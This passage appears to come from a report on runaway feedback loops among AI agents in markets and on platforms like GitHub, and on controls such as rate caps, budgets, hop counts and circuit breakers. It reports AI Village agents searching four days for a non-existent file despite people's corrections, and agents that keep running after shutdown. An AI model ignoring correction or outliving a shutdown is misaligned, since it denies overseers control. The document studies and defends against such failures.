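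The simple model fails because it treats the agents' rules as fixed. If Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have risen much above 650. It did, so they must have given up the anchor.

Evidence from older models supports this more weakly. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) let language models trade an asset that the experiment redeemed for 14 at the end, so the rules supplied an anchor. In markets of 20 identical agents, prices stayed close to 14 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, formed a bubble and crashed with Grok-2, and kept rising with GPT-3.5. All of these prices stayed much closer to 14 than the average of 19 markets with human traders. When six models traded together, prices stayed near 14 in two of three markets and formed a bubble in the other. Three runs are too few to estimate how often bubbles form, but all three had the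 same mix of models.

### Anchors that do not pay

To see why the steady models changed, Saxena and colleagues put one of them into a market with five Qwen3-14B agents. Bubbles formed in every run. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini first forecast 60, then switched to following the trend.

| Sixth agent | Rounds from start to peak | Rounds to halve after the peak | Its earnings per round | Average earnings of the five Qwen3-14B agents |
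|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 8.6 | not compared | not compared |
| GPT-5 Mini | 9.2 | 9.2 | 320 | 406 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6.1 | 5.9 | 536 | 388 |

In this comparison, GPT-5 Mini moved gradually, first blending the fundamental price with the trend. This damped the market and slowed the bubble, but it left GPT-5 Mini earning about a fifth less than the agents around it. Gemini-3-Flash predicted what the others would forecast and adjusted to that. This amplified the market, making the bubble shorter and sharper, and earned Gemini-3-Flash 38% more than its neighbours.

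The payment rule explains the switch. A forecast that is off by 7 or more earns nothing, so an agent that keeps forecasting the anchor of 60 earns nothing while the price is above 67. One agent can't bring the price back either, since that takes about three. Yet six Gemini-3-Flash agents kept the price at exactly 60, where each forecast earns the maximum of 1,300. Every agent would be better off if enough of them forecast 60, but no single agent gains by being the first to do so.

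This result comes from one simulated market, in which Saxena and colleagues told the agents to maximize their earnings. Traders and pricing programs usually have the same instruction, though, and their owners would probably retire a program that lost money on principle. Voluntary discounting therefore looks fragile in reinforcing markets, where the anchor is most needed and loses the most money.

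A platform can avoid the problem by building the anchor into its own rules. If the market price in this experiment were a mix of the usual formula and the fundamental price, with a weight of 0.48 on the fundamental price, it would be stable even with six agents at c = 2. Trends would then fade, so following them would no longer be profitable. But the platform would have to know the fundamental price, which is easy in an experiment and hard almost anywhere else.

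### Ignoring other bots

When the loop consists of messages or tasks instead of prices, a platform doesn't need to estimate value. It can stop one bot's actions from triggering another. This is discounting with a weight of 1, so the gain of that path is zero.

GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code, does this by default. Developers there set up workflows, which are sequences of steps that start when something happens, such as someone opening an issue to report a bug. Some workflows now run AI agents. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* explains that when an agent's workflow posts a comment or opens an issue through the standard bot account, no other workflow starts in response, which prevents endless loops.

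An agent can still pass on work deliberately, so GitHub limits the number of handoffs. By default, a run may assign one task to another agent and start one other workflow. GitHub's documentation explains the limit with an example in which a workflow starts three agents and each of them starts three more. That is a branching ratio of 3, and the fifth generation would have 243 agents. With a limit of one, the ratio is at most 1. The chain cannot grow, but the limit alone does not end it, so it could continue like the exchange between the two agents that answered each other for nine days. GitHub has separate controls for stopping a chain, including an optional deadline after which a workflow stops running and a step that waits for a person's approval.

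GitHub also enforces delays of 10 seconds between assignments and 5 seconds between workflow starts, which developers cannot switch off. According to the documentation, these delays spread out the load. They would only slightly slow a cascade with a ratio of 3, whereas the limit of one prevents it.

The rule against bot triggers depends on recognising a bot, and GitHub does this by its credentials. According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, the rule covers actions that a workflow performs with the built-in access token. If the workflow uses a person's access token instead, its actions trigger other workflows as if the person had performed them. In the documentation's example, a workflow labels each new issue, and the label starts the workflows that respond to labels only if the first workflow used a personal token. Developers use personal tokens on purpose when they want one workflow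 to start another, but this can also allow a loop to return.

The problem is worse on an open platform, where an agent may act through an ordinary account. Ignoring triggers from other bots also doesn't stop an agent from reading what they wrote. For example, GitHub lets workflows run on a schedule, so an agent that reviews all open issues every morning would still respond to other agents' issues once a day.

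The rule also blocks useful reactions. When a bot proposes a code change, developers usually want the automatic tests to run. GitHub therefore makes an exception and creates the test runs, but holds them until someone with permission to change the code approves them. A loop through this path then needs a person's approval in every round.

### Late reactions to real news

Other agents' actions often carry information, so an agent that reacts less to them also learns less from them. If costs double and the other sellers raise their prices, a seller that gives little weight to those prices will be slow to notice the change in costs.

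An agent with α = 0.2 covers about half of a real change in three rounds and 90% in eleven, so its response is delayed but eventually almost complete. A discounting agent never fully adjusts if its anchor stays fixed. If the right price rises from 100 to 150 and the agent gives an anchor of 100 a weight of 0.3, it will settle on 135 even when all the others have moved to 150.

Reacting can also be stabilizing. Roozbehani and colleagues note that more responsive demand may be desirable if electricity supply is volatile, although their model does not include that volatility. Suppose that a drop in wind removes 10% of supply at every price, and that a 1% higher price brings 1% more supply from other plants. The price must rise by roughly 10% if consumers ignore it, but only by about 7% if a 1% higher price also cuts demand by 0.5%. With these elasticities the gain is −0.5, so the loop is still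 stable. Discounting more than stability requires would only make the price spike larger.

The agent can update the anchor to remedy this, but updating it from market prices makes the anchor part of the loop. With the booksellers' gain of 1.268, a weight of 0.3 on the anchor was enough to stabilize the loop. If the anchor moves 5% of the way towards the current price each round, the price grows again, by about 4.5% a round. A slower update slows the growth, but any steady update towards the price eventually makes a loop with a gain above 1 diverge. The average of recent prices in a moving price band has the same weakness.

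The anchor has to follow something that the agents' own prices cannot move, such as a publisher's list price or an invoice from a supplier outside the loop. Even a seller's costs may depend on the agents' prices. If bordeebook had no copy, as Eisen suspected, it would have had to buy profnath's, the only other new copy on offer, so bordeebook's own price was pushing up its cost.

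## Using a rate cap to buy time to intervene

Unlike discounting, a rate cap doesn't require anyone to change the agents' rules or find an anchor that the agents' own prices do not move. A marketplace can refuse a seller's second price change of the day without knowing how the seller's program calculates prices or what the book is worth. It can do this to programs it doesn't own, and before anyone knows whether a loop exists. If there is a loop, the cap slows it, so a person who notices it may be able to stop it while the deviation is still small.

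### How long a round has to take

Let D be the time from the first deviation to the moment when somebody stops the loop. A loop with gain g and round interval T completes about D/T rounds in that time, so the deviation grows to g^(D/T) times its first size. To keep it below a multiple M, an operator needs

T ≥ D · ln g / ln M

If it takes five days to notice and stop a loop with the booksellers' gain of 1.268 per round, the deviation grows to 3.3 times its initial size at one round a day and 1.18 times at one round a week. Keeping it below 1.5 times requires rounds at least 2.9 days apart.

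These figures are averages, because rounds come in whole numbers. If the first deviation appears just before an agent's next action, two rounds 2.9 days apart both fall within the five days, and the deviation grows to 1.61 times its initial size. An operator who can never accept growth beyond 1.5 times has to allow only one round every five days.

The table gives the minimum interval for M = 1.5.

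| Gain | D = 10 minutes | D = 1 day | D = 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 15 seconds | 35 minutes | 2.9 hours |
| 1.268 | 5.9 minutes | 14 hours | 2.9 days |
| 2 | 17 minutes | 41 hours | 8.5 days |

A cap buys the most time in fast loops with a gain just above 1. At a gain of 1.01 and one round a second, a deviation doubles in 70 seconds, before most people could react. At one round an hour, it takes 70 hours, or almost three days. At a gain of 2, the interval between rounds has to be longer than D, so the cap effectively pauses the loop until somebody arrives.

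An operator who doesn't know the gain can set the cap from the observed growth. If a deviation now grows by half in ten minutes and a response takes a day, each round has to take 144 times as long to keep the deviation from growing by more than half before the response. This also requires knowing how long a round takes now.

### Whether anyone notices

The formula treats D as fixed, which is realistic if a person reviews every price each Monday. But if people notice only prices that look absurd, a cap delays the noticing as much as the growth. Suppose somebody notices once the deviation is A times its first size, and then needs a time R to stop the loop. The deviation at the stop is

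A · g^(R/T)

and the cap reduces only the second factor. If A is 10 and R is two days, the booksellers' gain leads to 16 times the first deviation at one round a day and 10.7 times at one a week. Checks at fixed times therefore make a cap more useful.

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) warns that an unattended loop without a stopping rule may take several consequential actions before anyone notices. This is a design argument without new data. *When Agents Do Not Stop* has some data on missing stopping rules. Its search found 68 endless loops in 47 of 6,549 projects, or fewer than 1%, and missed at least seven other loops.

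The frameworks these projects use offer limits on turns or steps, but developers may leave them out or put them in the wrong place. For example, a turn limit on an inner agent does not stop an outer loop that keeps calling that agent. In NVIDIA's ai-virtual-assistant, when the model returns an empty reply, the program adds a request for "a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again, with no limit on attempts.

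In 19 of the 68 loops, the conversation or other stored data also grows with each round. Suppose every call resends the whole conversation and adds 1,000 tokens to it. Under a cap of 100 calls a day, the program would send about 5 million tokens on the first day and 15 million on the second. The study examined source code, so it shows that nothing automatic would stop these loops, but not how soon their owners would notice.

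D also has to include the time it takes, after people notice a problem, for somebody with the power to halt the agents to do so. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist, and another agent created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then searched for the list for four days, while people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Each agent spent more than eight hours on the search before a person stepped in. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures.

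A cap can also keep D from growing. A reviewer who can check 40 actions an hour can keep up with ten agents limited to four actions an hour each. With a hundred such agents, 2,880 unchecked actions pile up in eight hours, and the reviewer would need 72 hours to check them. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load per reviewer, and slowing the system or pausing less important agents when the load exceeds it. They also suggest planting known errors among the actions that reviewers see. An operator could estimate part of D by timing how long reviewers take to catch these errors.

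### Limits that end a loop

A turn limit of N rounds lets a deviation grow to at most g^N times its initial size, even if nobody notices. A rate cap of one round per time T lets it grow by a factor of g^(D/T) during a delay D before someone intervenes. The two factors are equal when D/T = N, but under a rate cap the deviation can keep growing until someone intervenes.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 20 to 50 steps as a typical limit for one agent, alongside a budget for tokens, time or money. That is reasonable when each step costs about the same, as with repeated model calls. It is far too high for a price spiral, since twenty rounds at the booksellers' gain multiply a deviation more than a hundredfold. The guide also recommends stopping an agent whose last few steps changed nothing. This catches a program that repeats the same failed call, but it misses a price spiral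 because the price changes every round. It probably wouldn't have stopped the two agents that answered each other for nine days either, since they kept producing new material.

A hop count travels with a message and drops by one each time an agent forwards it. When the count reaches zero, nobody may forward the message. Internet packets carry such a counter to keep them from circulating forever. With a branching ratio of 1.25 and a limit of ten hops, one message leads to at most about 42 others on average. With a ratio of 3, it can lead to more than 88,000, so the number of recipients needs a limit too. A hop count also fails if an agent writes a new message instead of forwarding the old one, because the count starts over. Two sellers who watch each other's prices exchange no messages, so they have nothing to attach a counter to.

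A total budget limits the agents' combined spending. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents working for one company that could tolerate a loss of $250,000 in a trading day. Each agent was limited to $50,000 per order and had a cap on its order rate. When news of a price rise made many of them buy at once, the company's losses averaged 2.4 times this tolerance, although every order was within the limits. Under the same limits, ten agents stayed within the tolerance, but a thousand exceeded it 48-fold.

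Mohammadi then added a shared ledger that counted 52% of each purchase's value as a loss before approving it, because only one purchase in twenty would lose more than that. The ledger approved about $480,000 of purchases, which lost a quarter of their value on average, so the company lost about half of what it could tolerate, regardless of the number of agents. An alternative was to halt all the agents once observed losses reached the tolerance. Final losses were then 1.03 times the tolerance if losses were observed immediately, and 2.2 times if they were observed 50 time steps late, which was as long as the whole rush to buy.

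The simulation shows how much delayed detection can increase losses and why limits on each agent do not add up to a limit on the group, but its agents react to shared news, not to each other. The ledger also depends on correct prices for risk. If the charges ignore that losses tend to occur together, the real loss can exceed the budget. A budget that refills every day is itself a rate cap on losses instead of actions. A budget stops only loops that use it up, so it would not have stopped the booksellers, whose price changes cost them nothing.

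### Delays and circuit breakers in current proposals

Reid and colleagues list two controls for markets in which many agents react at once, though they state that they make no policy recommendations. One is the mandatory transaction delay mentioned earlier, which they describe as "slowing and damping" the feedback loop. The other is market-wide monitoring, with circuit breakers that respond in stages.

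A delay slows a reinforcing loop if every path around the loop includes it and other agents can't react to pending orders. For example, two agents that react within a second take two hours per round if each has to wait an hour. The delay damps the loop only if the deviation fades or some orders lapse during the wait.

A delay can even start the swings in an overshooting loop. Reid and colleagues give an example of such a loop, in which shopping agents rush to the cheapest insurance or energy company, the company raises its price in response, and the agents rush to the next one. If their switching closes 80% of the price gap between two companies each hour, the gap soon disappears. A two-hour delay would instead make the gap swing ever wider, as late corrections did in the earlier examples.

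Reid and colleagues also list a clearance period for purchases, during which a person can cancel a transaction. This is safer than a fixed delay if somebody checks pending orders against current prices and cancels the outdated ones. For the mandatory delay, they cite *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), which discusses fragile economies but leaves open how best to intervene, so the claim about damping still needs evidence.

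*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar stages. The mildest would raise transaction costs or impose rate limits on unusually fast agents, and the most severe would pause all non-essential agents. After a halt, someone would analyze the case, and activity would resume once they had contained the problem.

Such a system can keep a cap loose until an alarm goes off. In the loop with a gain of 1.01 and one round a second, an alarm set at 1.5 times the initial deviation goes off after 41 seconds. If a person then needs 30 minutes to stop the loop, the deviation grows by another factor of 60 million without a cap. If the alarm triggers a cap of one round a minute, the deviation grows by only 35% in that time, to about twice its initial size. The cap again has to exempt agents that correct the deviation.

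One alarm signal that Tomašev and colleagues suggest, a rapid rise in transactions between agents, would have missed two booksellers who each changed a price once a day. Reid and colleagues also note that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted infrastructure that others depend on.

Regulators already require hard limits in conventional automated trading. Wang and Saxena cite US rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and EU rules that require a way to cancel all unexecuted orders. None of the 15 academic designs for language-model traders that they reviewed describes a halt that works without waiting for the model.

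### Slower traders in a simulated crash

Wang and Saxena also tested the effect of slower decisions. They simulated an hour of trading in one asset, with 400 agents that traded the way the model DeepSeek had in earlier tests. Without the agents, a large outside sale would have pushed the price down by 9.2%. The table gives the deepest fall with the agents trading.

| Time between an agent's decisions | Deepest fall | Added by the agents |
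|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 35.9% | 26.7 points |
| 120 seconds | 24.6% | 15.4 points |
| 240 seconds | 17.3% | 8.1 points |

Each doubling of the interval between decisions removed a little under half of the agents' contribution. Slower decisions gave the price time to recover, because other traders in the simulation always bought when it was below its true value. In a real panic, buyers may withdraw.

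Hard stops did better. One froze the agents' orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall, and another stopped any agent that had lost 3%. Each brought the fall back to 9.2%. But when agents sold their shares at a 3% loss instead of just stopping, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each sale pushed other agents over their limits. A stop should therefore not be an action that other agents react to.

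### Costs and the division of work

The freeze also interrupted normal trading. In an hour without a shock, it halted the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and agents that traded like Gemini 2.4 times. A less sensitive trigger reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5. Mohammadi's ledger approved all routine purchases but only 14% of those in the rush, and some of the purchases it did not approve may have been sensible.

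A permanent cap has drawbacks even when no loop exists. If price changes must be at least 2.9 days apart, a seller whose costs rise just after a change has to sell at the old price for almost three days. This is a reason to use caps that tighten after an alarm. Exemptions also reduce the drawbacks, but they can leave a path open for a loop. GitHub lets developers limit how often each person may start a workflow, for example to five runs an hour, but by default the limit does not apply to anyone with permission to change the code.

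GitHub's limit cancels excess runs instead of queuing them, so it can also lower the branching ratio. One example in the documentation combines a limit of five runs per person per hour with a two-hour deadline. This allows about ten runs per person, so a rate cap with a deadline works as a total budget. *Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (2026) describes a similar combination for crypto trading. A program between the agent and the exchange approves, reduces or blocks each order, and applies cooldowns and limits on order rate and size.

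The next table shows what each measure contributes in a loop with a gain of 1.268 and one round a day. The cap allows one round every three days. The discount gives an anchor a weight of 0.1, which is too little to stabilize the loop. The stop requires a person's approval after every five rounds.

| Measures | Deviation after 5 days | After 30 days if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 times | about 1,200 times |
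| Cap | 1.5 times | 11 times |
| Discount | 1.9 times | 53 times |
| Cap and discount | 1.2 times | 3.8 times |
| Cap, discount and stop | 1.2 times | 1.9 times |

If somebody responds within five days, the cap and the discount keep the deviation small and the stop never takes effect. The stop matters when the estimate of D is wrong. With rounds three days apart, it takes effect on day 15, so a working team has two weeks to deal with the loop before the stop interrupts its business. The stop also has to reach every agent in the loop. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can keep running after the agent that started them has shut down, and they recommend passing the shutdown on to them and giving every agent a time limit.
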